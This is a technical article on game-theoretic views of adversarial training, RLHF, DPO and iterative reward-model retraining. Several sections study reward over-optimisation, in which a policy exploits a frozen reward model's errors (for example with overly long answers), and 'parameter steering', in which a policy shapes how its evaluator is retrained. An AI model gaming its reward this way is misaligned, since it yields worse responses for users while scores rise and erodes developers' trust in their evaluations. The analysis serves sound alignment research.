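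Robey and colleagues argue that the surrogate is suitable for the classifier but not for the attacker. A misclassified item has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2$, so a classifier with a low average loss must make few errors. But an attacker that raises the loss does not necessarily cause an error. Suppose that there are ten classes and the attacker can produce either of two outcomes:

- The correct class gets a probability of 0.11, one other class gets 0.09 and the rest get 0.10 each. The loss is 2.21, but the prediction is still correct.
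- The correct class gets 0.49 and one other class gets 0.51. The loss is only 0.71, but the prediction is wrong.

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy chooses the first and fails to cause a misclassification. This cannot happen with two classes, because the classifier is then wrong exactly when the correct class's probability falls below one half.

They propose that the attacker instead maximise the margin by which some wrong class beats the correct one,

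$$\max_{j \ne y} \big[f_\theta(x + \delta)_j - f_\theta(x + \delta)_y\big].$$

For any classifier, if any permitted change causes an error, the change with the largest margin does too, provided the attacker finds the true maximum. The classifier still minimises cross-entropy, so the players have different objectives and the game is general-sum. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates this argument.

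The new game still has a leader and a follower. A gradient step that holds the attack fixed can now miss part of the effect of the attacker's response, as in the general-sum example of Fiez and colleagues. Robey and colleagues' proposed algorithm nevertheless holds the attack fixed.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 against the standard method, in which the attacker takes ten gradient steps on cross-entropy. The table shows accuracy under a similar attack with 40 steps.

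| Training method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Both players use cross-entropy | 45.91% | 39.45% |
| Attacker uses the margin | 45.22% | 45.00% |

The new method prevented the usual decline late in training, but its best network was no more robust than the old method's best. So in this test, the flaw in the surrogate made little difference to robustness if one stopped training at the right time.

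### How the attacker differs from a GAN's second network

As in a GAN, the order of moves can matter, and an equilibrium can exist with mixing over networks even when none exists with single networks. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis give adversarial training as a motivating application, but their convergence theorem does not cover the standard training of deep classifiers either. They also prove that gradient training can find an approximate equilibrium when the players choose only the inputs to two networks with fixed random weights. In adversarial training, however, the classifier's weights change.

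The main difference from a GAN is that the attacker has no network of its own. It starts a new search for every item and keeps nothing afterwards, so it has no outdated strategy to unlearn, unlike the discriminator in the Dirac-GAN. If it finds its best response each time, training is close to ordinary minimisation of the worst-case loss and may settle at a local minimax point.

The answer depends on how well the attacker searches. Robey and colleagues trained a classifier against an attacker that took only one gradient step. At the end of training, the classifier correctly classified 94% of the items this attacker altered, but fewer than 2% of those altered by an attacker that took 40 steps.

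The players' roles also differ, because the network that classifies items moves second in a GAN, but in adversarial training it moves first and is the only network. Farnia and Ozdaglar tested GANs for a Nash equilibrium by freezing the opponent after training, but the same test here requires first choosing an attack rule to freeze. In the one-feature game, every attack rule is a best response to $w = 0$, but only the rules that make the feature useless form an equilibrium with $w = 0$.

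## Is ordinary reward-model training a game?

RLHF seems closer to a GAN than adversarial training is, because one network produces outputs and another scores them. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a GAN for text with ordinary reinforcement learning software, using the software's policy model as the generator and its reward model as the discriminator.

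This comparison concerns only what each network does. A GAN is a game because of how the two networks' losses are connected:

- the evaluator's loss depends on what the generator currently produces;
- the payoffs are opposed;
- the networks train together, so each can respond to the other.

One-shot RLHF, in which developers fit the reward model once and then freeze it, has none of these properties.

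### Testing the analogy

The text GAN of Chi and colleagues is a useful comparison because its discriminator has almost the same loss as a reward model. A "student" language model $G$ learns to imitate a stronger "teacher" from the teacher's written responses alone. The discriminator $D$ scores responses and tries to put the teacher's response $y_t$ above the student's. Its loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_t)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(D(x, y_t) - D(x, G(x))\big)\Big].$$

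The reward model's loss, $L(r)$, has the same form as the discriminator's, with the response a person chose, $y^w$, replacing the teacher's and the rejected one, $y^l$, replacing the student's. But the discriminator's loss contains $G(x)$, the student's latest output, so it changes whenever the student does. In $L(r)$, both responses come from a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and the policy $\pi$ does not appear.

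Although a language model often wrote the responses in the dataset, the policy cannot change the comparisons that people have already made when it is trained with reinforcement learning. In the standard procedure that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes, annotators compare pairs of responses from the supervised fine-tuned model. That model is the reference policy, which stays fixed during reinforcement learning.

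The payoffs are not opposed either. Let $J(\pi, r)$ be the policy's objective, its expected reward minus the KL penalty with weight $\tau$. A better policy raises $J$ and leaves $L$ unchanged. Adding 1 to every score raises $J$ by 1 without affecting $L$, which depends only on differences between scores.

A GAN with the non-saturating loss is not zero-sum, but the two networks still conflict, because the generator's loss falls and the discriminator's rises when the discriminator mistakes generated items for real ones. By contrast, a reward model's loss doesn't rise when the policy finds a response that the reward model scores too highly.

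Finally, the reward model finishes training before the policy starts. Chi and colleagues say this distinguishes conventional reinforcement learning with a reward model from their method. The order alone would not rule out a game, since the leader in a Stackelberg game also commits first. But a Stackelberg leader takes the follower's response into account, and $L$ does not depend on what the policy will do with the scores.

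The game description is more plausible for iterative RLHF. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats the loop as a contest between a "model player", which fits the reward model to all the human data so far, and a policy "adversary", which finds the biggest exploit. In one-shot RLHF, each side moves only once, so the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, but the reward model is not retrained to correct them.

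### An equilibrium in name only

One-shot RLHF still ends at a Nash equilibrium in one sense. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model that minimises $L$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises $J(\pi, \hat r)$. Since $L$ does not depend on the policy, $\hat r$ is a best response to every policy, including $\hat\pi$. By definition, $\hat\pi$ is also a best response to $\hat r$. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the general-sum game in which the reward model's payoff is $-L$ and the policy's payoff is $J$.

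The same is true whenever someone solves one optimisation problem and uses the answer in a second. Suppose a shop uses last year's sales to estimate how demand depends on price, then chooses the price with the highest estimated profit. No other estimate fits the sales better, and no other price has a higher estimated profit. The estimate and the price therefore form a Nash equilibrium, but saying so adds nothing to the description of the two calculations.

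Game theory is useful when each player's best choice depends on what the other does. In that case an equilibrium may not exist, the order of moves may matter, and training may go round in circles. None of these problems arises from the interaction between the policy and the reward model:

- An equilibrium exists as long as each optimisation problem has a solution.
- The order of moves doesn't matter if the best reward model is unique, because it is the same whatever the policy does. The Nash equilibrium is then also the Stackelberg equilibrium with either player as leader. In practice the reward model is never quite unique, because the comparisons leave a constant for each prompt undetermined. But as Rafailov and colleagues show, this constant makes no difference to the optimal policy.
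- The networks would not circle each other even if developers trained both at once on these objectives.

To see why they would not circle, let $\phi$ be the reward model's weights and $\theta$ the policy's. For small gradient steps at equal speeds, the matrix that governs small disturbances is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -\nabla^2_{\phi\phi} L & 0 \\ \nabla^2_{\theta\phi} J & \nabla^2_{\theta\theta} J \end{pmatrix}.$$

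The top right block is zero because the policy does not affect the reward model's loss, so the eigenvalues are those of the two diagonal blocks. Both blocks are symmetric, so their eigenvalues are real and there is no rotation. In the Dirac-GAN, the diagonal entries were zero and the rotation came entirely from the off-diagonal ones.

A reward model may still reach only a local minimum, and reinforcement learning may be unstable, but these problems would exist without a second player.

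### What the policy learns

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and that 75% of annotators prefer A. If $\Delta = r(A) - r(B)$, the reward model's loss is

$$-0.75 \log \sigma(\Delta) - 0.25 \log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

This is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.75$, so $\Delta = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that maximises $J$ for any reward function:

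$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y)/\tau}\; \pi^{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The odds of A against B are therefore the reference policy's odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\tau}$, which is $3^{1/\tau}$ in this example. If the reference policy gives both responses the same probability, the results are:

| KL weight $\tau$ | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
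|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% |

The annotators and the reward model are the same in every row, and only the KL weight, which the developers choose, changes. At $\tau = 1$ the policy reproduces the annotators' split, but this depends on both the weight and the even reference policy.

The ideal GAN has no such setting. If 75% of the items in its dataset are A, the generator produces A 75% of the time at equilibrium. The discriminator then outputs one half for both items, whereas the reward model still scores A above B by $\ln 3$ after the policy has finished training.

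The two methods also produce B for different reasons. In a GAN, if the generator produced too little of B, the discriminator would learn to rate B as more likely to be real, and the generator would gain by producing more of it. In RLHF, only the KL penalty keeps B in the policy's output.

It is possible to describe RLHF as matching a distribution, though. For each prompt, the policy's objective equals

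$$\tau \log Z(x) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}_x(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

so maximising it means making $\pi$ as close as possible to $\pi^*$. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, interpret $\pi^*$ as a weighted geometric average of the reference policy and a distribution proportional to $e^{r}$, with weights of 1 and $1/\tau$. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) describes both stages in similar terms. Fitting the reward model amounts to imitating the chosen responses, and reinforcement learning then transfers the result to the policy.

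RLHF is less like a GAN than this makes it sound, because the target $\pi^*$ is already fixed when the policy starts to learn. The developers build that target from the reward model, the reference policy and the KL weight, and it is not the distribution of any dataset.

### One fit instead of two

Rafailov and colleagues use the formula for $\pi^*$ to remove the separate reward model. They rearrange it to express the reward in terms of the policy:

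$$r(x, y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. For a policy $\pi$ that is still in training, call the remaining term $r_\pi(x, y) = \tau \log \big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi^{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives

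$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = L(r_\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\pi(x, y^w) - r_\pi(x, y^l)\big)\Big].$$

This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains one network on one loss with a fixed dataset. In the example, the loss is lowest when $\tau$ times the log odds equals $\ln 3$, so the odds are again 3 to 1 at $\tau = 1$ and 9 to 1 at $\tau = 0.5$. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO and did at least as well on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

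An ideal GAN can also be written as a single minimisation, since with the best discriminator the generator minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence. But estimating this divergence requires a discriminator that keeps learning as the generator's output changes, whereas DPO needs only the comparisons that people have already made.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy prefers the responses that people prefer. This condition may fail if the reference policy strongly favours the wrong response. Suppose the reference odds of A to B in the example were 1 to 9. At $\tau = 1$ the optimal odds would be 1 to 3, so the policy would usually answer B even though 75% of annotators prefer A.

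This is a real problem, but RLHF and DPO share it. With the same 75% preference and a policy that can represent any odds, the DPO loss is also lowest at 1 to 3. So the two methods still have the same optimum, even though it disagrees with the annotators. They may differ more in how training approaches that optimum. Yang and colleagues point out that DPO's gradient weakens as the policy improves on the reference, so training can stall while the policy still prefers the wrong response. This would be a failure to optimise a single loss, with no opponent involved.

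### What a frozen reward model permits

A reward model only approximates what people want. If a policy optimises the model's scores too far, response quality can fall while the scores keep rising, which is known as over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

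They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each frozen proxy. One method was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

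where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for the two methods. The first curve returns to the starting score at twice the distance of its peak, and the second at about 2.7 times. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

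Gao and colleagues suggest that the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy may then write answers that are far too long. Random errors in the scores would not be enough to explain the fall, because under Gao and colleagues' simplest assumptions they make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but do not make it drop. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the problem to optimisation that pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

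The reward models in this experiment trained only on samples from the original policy, whereas a GAN's discriminator keeps training on new samples from the generator. If a generator produced an unrealistic image that scored highly, the discriminator would soon learn to score it lower. A frozen reward model keeps giving a bad response the same high score, however often the policy produces it. Farnia and Ozdaglar created a similar situation by freezing the discriminators of trained GANs, and the generators' objectives improved while their images lost all their quality.

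So it can be misleading to call the end point of one-shot RLHF an equilibrium. Without a KL penalty, the policy's best response to the reward model is to give only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. When Gao and colleagues trained past the peak in gold score, the policy moved closer to this equilibrium as its gold score fell. A KL penalty moves the equilibrium closer to the reference policy, but in their experiments it acted much like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Every KL weight gives a Nash equilibrium, whether or not the policy's responses are good.

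In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran more recent experiments with larger models and more data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they chose the $n$, up to 8,192, at which best-of-$n$ sampling gave the highest gold score. This peak score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

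In their theoretical model, the growth is so slow because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different responses and provide no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about $2M$ responses, which gains at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log 2M}$ if the gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A KL divergence of $K$ separately limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow in line with $\log M$.

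The evidence for this exact formula is mixed. With the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which fits better. With the larger proxies, the square root fit better when the labels had no noise. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and used no human judgements.

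Over-optimisation doesn't require a contest between two networks, and it also occurs with other kinds of evaluator. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes reinforcement learning scored by rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In a test on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. By step 600, the gap had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points. Aouad and colleagues note that researchers have found the same rise and fall with direct methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model.

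Not every imperfect reward model leads to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. This proxy still ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-$n$ sampling with it does not make the responses worse on average as $n$ grows. The damage depends on whether the errors favour responses that the policy can learn to produce.

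Chi and colleagues tested the effect of freezing a reward model more directly. In one version, they trained a discriminator on the outputs of a fixed student, froze it, and used it as a reward model. After about 300 steps, the student was writing excessively long responses, up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words). When the discriminator kept learning alongside the student, training remained stable for thousands of steps. The discriminators in the two versions also had different training schedules, so freezing may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits the idea that a reward model is much harder to exploit if it keeps learning from the policy's new outputs.

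## What changes when the reward model is retrained on the policy's outputs?

In iterative RLHF, the reward model trains on comparisons of the policy's latest responses, so the policy affects the reward model's loss. This connection, which one-shot RLHF lacks, makes the two networks players in a game.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the same distinction for learning agents in general. A learner can treat the other agents as a fixed part of its environment while they are frozen, but not while they are also learning.

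### Why the game is general-sum

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, start with a simplified reward model that predicts the true quality $U(x, y)$ of single responses. In their simulations its loss is

$$L(\theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(r_\phi(x, y) - U(x, y)\big)^2\Big] + \Omega(\phi),$$

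where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the weights of the policy and the reward model, and $\Omega$ is a regularisation term, such as a penalty on large weights. The policy matters because the average is over the responses it writes. In one-shot RLHF, the matrix that governs small disturbances had a zero block in the top right. That block is now $-\nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L$, so the networks can circle each other.

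The reward model's and the policy's payoffs are still not opposed. A reward model has a low loss when its scores are accurate, whether they are high or low. Correcting the score of an underrated good response lowers the reward model's loss and raises the policy's payoff, while correcting the score of an overrated bad response lowers both. A GAN's discriminator, by contrast, always lowers its loss by reducing its estimate of the probability that a generated item is real, if its other estimates stay the same.

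The policy's influence may also make no difference. If the reward model can represent the true quality exactly and is trained without regularisation, the same scores minimise its loss whatever the policy outputs, as long as the policy gives every response some probability. The influence matters when the reward model is too simple, has too little data or is strongly regularised.

### An example with one number

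Suppose the policy outputs a single number $y$ with true quality $U(y) = 4y - y^2$. The best output is 2, with quality 4. The reward model is a straight line, $r(y) = wy$, so it cannot represent this curve. It trains only on the policy's current output. The policy maximises $wy - 0.1y^2$, where the second term stands in for the KL penalty. This is a much smaller version of an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues.

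The reward model's best response is to make its line pass through the point $(y, U(y))$, which gives $w = 4 - y$. The policy's best response to $w$ is $y = 5w$. Both conditions hold at $y \approx 3.33$ and $w \approx 0.67$, so this pair is a Nash equilibrium, with a quality of only 2.22.

The reward model scores the policy's output at exactly 2.22, so it makes no error on the data it is trained on. But its line slopes upwards where the true quality is falling steeply. Retraining again on the same output would not reveal this mismatch.

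Ordinary training leads to this equilibrium. If the reward model refits completely after each small policy step, the policy follows $dy/dt = 4 - 1.2y$, which settles at $y = 3.33$. If the reward model learns at a tenth of the policy's speed, both models spiral into the same point when they start close to it.

The policy would do better if its optimization accounted for the refitting. After refitting, $wy$ equals $U(y)$, so the policy's payoff is $4y - 1.1y^2$. This is highest at $y \approx 1.82$, the Stackelberg equilibrium with the policy as leader, where the quality is 3.97.

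### The parameter-steering term

Gauthier and colleagues derive the leader's gradient for the general case. Let $J(\theta, \phi)$ be the policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty, and let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the reward model's best response. The leader maximises

$$F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)).$$

At the best response, $\nabla_\phi L(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) = 0$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\theta$ gives the matrix version of the follower's response in Fiez and colleagues' general-sum games:

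$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\big[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi} L\big]^{-1} \nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L.$$

The chain rule then gives the leader's gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta F = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi J}_{\text{parameter steering}}.$$

PPO and similar algorithms use only the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second term describes how the policy's outputs change the reward model's weights and how that change affects the policy's score. This term would vanish in a zero-sum game but usually does not here, because the reward model does not minimise $J$.

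Influence functions make the steering term easier to interpret. In statistics, an influence function measures how the best-fitting weights would move if one data point counted slightly more. For a response $y$ with individual loss $\ell$, it is

$$\mathcal{I}(x, y) = -\big[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi} L\big]^{-1} \nabla_\phi \ell(x, y; \phi^*).$$

If the policy writes $y$ more often, the reward model's weights move in the direction $\mathcal{I}(x, y)$. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of the reward with respect to $\phi$ over the policy's responses. The policy's average score then changes in proportion to $\langle \bar g, \mathcal{I}(x, y) \rangle$. Gauthier and colleagues show that the leader's gradient is therefore an ordinary policy gradient with an adjusted reward:

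$$\tilde r(x, y) = r_{\phi^*}(x, y) + \langle \bar g, \mathcal{I}(x, y) \rangle.$$

In the one-number example, the steering term for a candidate output $y'$ is $-(y'/y)\,(wy' - U(y'))$. The table gives its value at the Nash equilibrium, where $y \approx 3.33$.

| Candidate $y'$ | Score $wy'$ | True quality | Steering term | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.67 | −5 | +1.30 | 0.63 |
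| 2 | 1.33 | 4 | +1.60 | 2.93 |
| 3.33 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 0 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 0 | −3.20 | −0.53 |

The reward model scores 4 above 2, but the adjusted reward reverses this order. Gauthier and colleagues call such a policy self-correcting because it discounts overrated responses and favours underrated ones.

The first row is an exception, with a positive steering term even though the reward model overrates −1. Lowering the score for −1 would require a larger $w$, which would also raise the score of the policy's usual output. A leader maximises its own payoff, which need not maximise true quality. For example, if the cost were $0.5y^2$, the Nash equilibrium would be at the best output, 2, while the Stackelberg equilibrium would be at 1.33, with a quality of 3.56.

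The same derivation works for pairwise comparisons, where the reward model compares a response from the policy with one from the reference policy. The error that drives the steering term is then the difference between the predicted and true probabilities that people prefer the policy's response.

### Do neural reward models meet the assumptions?

The derivation treats the reward model as if it trained close to convergence between policy updates. It also assumes that:

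- the set of prompts and responses is compact;
- the policy's probabilities, the rewards and the losses change smoothly with the weights, and the policy gives every response a positive probability;
- for every policy, the reward model's loss is strongly convex in its weights, with a minimum away from the boundary.

A strongly convex loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum. Without strong convexity, the reward model might have several best responses, or the inverse matrix in the formula might not exist. The loss of a neural network with hidden layers is generally not strongly convex in the network's weights, for the same reason that a GAN's payoff is not concave in the discriminator's weights.

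Gauthier and colleagues tested the assumption on a small reward model at 81 points during training. The smallest eigenvalue of $\nabla^2_{\phi\phi} L$ was negative at every point, and as low as −10.2. The reward model was therefore not at a minimum of its loss at any of these points, so the formula for its best response did not strictly apply.

The steering gradient from the full formula pointed in nearly the same direction as the one from a simplified formula that replaces the inverse matrix with the identity. Their average cosine similarity was 0.956. This supports the simplification, but both formulas could still mispredict how the reward model would respond.

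### Alignment collapse and its correction

Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for what can happen when a policy ignores the steering term. The policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces those errors. In a variant described in an appendix, retraining corrects the errors, but by then the policy has shifted to other responses that the reward model overrates. The equilibrium in the one-number example requires neither process. At that equilibrium, the reward model scores the policy's output correctly but the alternatives incorrectly.

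Their proof of a bad outcome also uses a linear reward model. The policy moves to its exact best response in every round, while the reward model takes small gradient steps. Under some further conditions, the policy converges to a point worse than the true optimum.

Their proposed correction, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the steering term to the policy's objective. Computing the exact term is too expensive for large networks, so they replace the inverse matrix with the identity, the average gradient $\bar g$ with the gradient for the response itself, and the best-response weights with the current ones. The resulting "relaxed" correction is

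$$-\big(r_\phi(x, y) - U(x, y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y)\|^2.$$

Unlike the exact term, this never favours an overrated response. But it requires the true quality $U$, which developers do not know, so a "lookahead" version estimates the correction from the change in a response's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If the latest update lowered the score, the reward model had probably overrated the response.

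### Testing the correction

The first test was a larger version of the one-number game. The policy produced 50 numbers, only three of which affected the true quality, and the reward model was linear. Over 300 rounds of ordinary training, the policy increasingly used the other 47 numbers to raise its score, and the true quality fell. With the relaxed correction, the policy came close to the best output.

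The second test used a reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units, and each policy output consisted of 10 numbers. In each of 4,000 rounds, the reward model trained on the policy's 50 latest outputs, five of them new. Ordinary training approached the best output and then drifted away, while corrected training converged close to it. The result held across five random seeds.

The correction had an advantage in both tests because it used the true quality directly, while ordinary training used only the reward model's scores. The improvement could therefore come from this extra information as well as from foresight.

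Two further tests suggest simpler remedies. Ordinary training largely avoided the collapse when the reward model had 256 units per layer instead of 32. With the smaller reward model, ordinary training also came close to the best output if the reward model kept training on all past outputs. Increasing the number of stored outputs from 1 to 500 did not reliably help.

For the language model test, the policy started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The reward model was DeBERTa-v3-base, a smaller network, with only its final layer trained. The pairwise loss is convex in that layer's weights, so this setting was closer to the theory than training the whole network would be.

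In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short responses to one prompt. Ordinary training selected the response with the highest score, and FPO selected the one with the highest corrected score. The policy then learned to imitate the selected response. A frozen copy of the original language model replaced human judges. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

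| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead result is more relevant to practice because that version selects responses without access to their true quality. Its advantage was small (one-sided $p = 0.029$) and came from a single training run.

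The relaxed version's larger advantage has another possible explanation. The frozen judge was a copy of the policy's starting model, and it measured a response's quality by the probability it assigned to that response. A correction based on these scores may therefore have worked partly by keeping the policy close to its starting model, much as a KL penalty would.

### Who moves first?

Researchers disagree about which network should be the leader. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes STA-RLHF, a method by Makar-Limanov and colleagues (2024), in which the policy leads and the reward model follows. In *PARL* (2023), Chakraborty and colleagues make the reward model the leader. According to Gauthier and colleagues, *PARL* also derives a steering gradient for this order.

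If the policy moves first in the game, it is optimized to account for how its responses will change the reward model, whereas putting the reward model first represents a designer who anticipates how the policy will respond to a reward. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes influencing an interaction by moving first from influencing it by writing the payoff rules, and a reward designer who moves first does both.

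The result also depends on the leader's goal, as the one-number example shows.

| Leader | Leader's goal | $w$ | Output $y$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Nash equilibrium) | – | 0.67 | 3.33 | 2.22 |
| Policy | High score, low cost | 2.18 | 1.82 | 3.97 |
| Reward model | Accurate score for the policy's output | 0.67 | 3.33 | 2.22 |
| Reward designer | High true quality | 0.40 | 2 | 4 |

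Moving first doesn't help a reward model trained only for accuracy here, because its error at the Nash equilibrium is already zero. (It could also reach zero error with $w = 0$, which leads the policy to output 0.) A designer who cares about quality chooses $w = 0.4$. This reward gives the policy's output a score of 0.8 instead of the correct 4, but leads the policy to the best output. So an inaccurate reward can be better than an accurate one if the designer knows how the policy will respond.

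Gauthier and colleagues call the policy-first order natural because the reward model trains on responses the policy has already generated. But the policy also trains on scores from a reward model that has already been fitted, so timing alone does not determine which network leads. In ordinary iterative RLHF, neither network's update accounts for how the other will respond. If training converges to a point where each network is a best response to the other, that point is a Nash equilibrium and need not be either Stackelberg solution.

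Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, tried both the policy and the reward model as leader. They trained simulated robots to imitate an expert from one recorded run. The reward model learned to score the expert's behaviour above the robot's, and the policy learned to maximise that score. When the policy led, the reward model trained almost to convergence on the policy's current behaviour before the policy took a few steps. When the reward model led, it was updated more conservatively and trained on behaviour from all past policies.

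After 2 million steps on five movement tasks, the policy-first version reached 87–99% of the expert's performance and the reward-first version reached 93–101%. The policy-first version adapted faster when the expert began hopping backwards, because the reward model had no old rankings to unlearn, but the reward-first version adapted faster when the robot became 20% heavier.

Both orders can work, but these algorithms only approximate Stackelberg play. Each leaves out the derivative of the follower's response, so neither includes a steering term. In practice, choosing a leader meant choosing how far to train each network and which data to keep.

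### Does repeated retraining reduce over-optimisation?

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised the policy for 6,000 PPO steps.

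Retraining the reward model reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. When the policy restarted from the supervised model in every round, the fourth-round gold scores stayed positive even at high divergences. The gap between the gold and proxy scores also narrowed over the rounds. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

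The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far. This gave later reward models more data, which could explain part of the benefit. But gold scores also improved when the amount of data stayed constant, so the newer responses seem to have helped too.

The results also depended on where the policy started each round. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement but did not fix the worst runs.

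Wang and colleagues argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. The evidence suggests this depends on how developers retrain. The collapse in Gauthier and colleagues' small experiments occurred when the reward model was too simple and saw only recent outputs, and the policy was not restarted. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all the data and restarting the policy. Neither group used human judges, and both trained small models, so it is uncertain how well these remedies would work at larger scale.

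Wolf and colleagues did not test whether their networks had reached an equilibrium. A narrow gap between proxy and gold scores would not show that they had, because the policy might still be able to raise its proxy score. A narrow gap also does not guarantee good responses, since in the one-number example the gap was zero at an equilibrium with poor quality. The rise in gold scores is more direct evidence that retraining improved the policy.

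## Which methods train a reward model as a GAN trains its discriminator?

The methods closest to GAN training learn a reward from demonstrations (examples of good behaviour) rather than from comparisons, and their link to GANs can be derived mathematically. Some newer methods train a language model's reward model against a policy or a generator of deliberate mistakes, but their games differ from a GAN's.

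The methods also differ in whether the reward model is still useful after training. At the equilibrium of an ideal GAN, the discriminator outputs one half for every item, so its output is useless as a reward.

### Why demonstrations lead to a game

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer, from an expert's behaviour, the reward that the expert was pursuing. A common version, maximum entropy IRL, assumes that the expert gives response $y$ to a prompt with probability

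$$p_r(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}.$$

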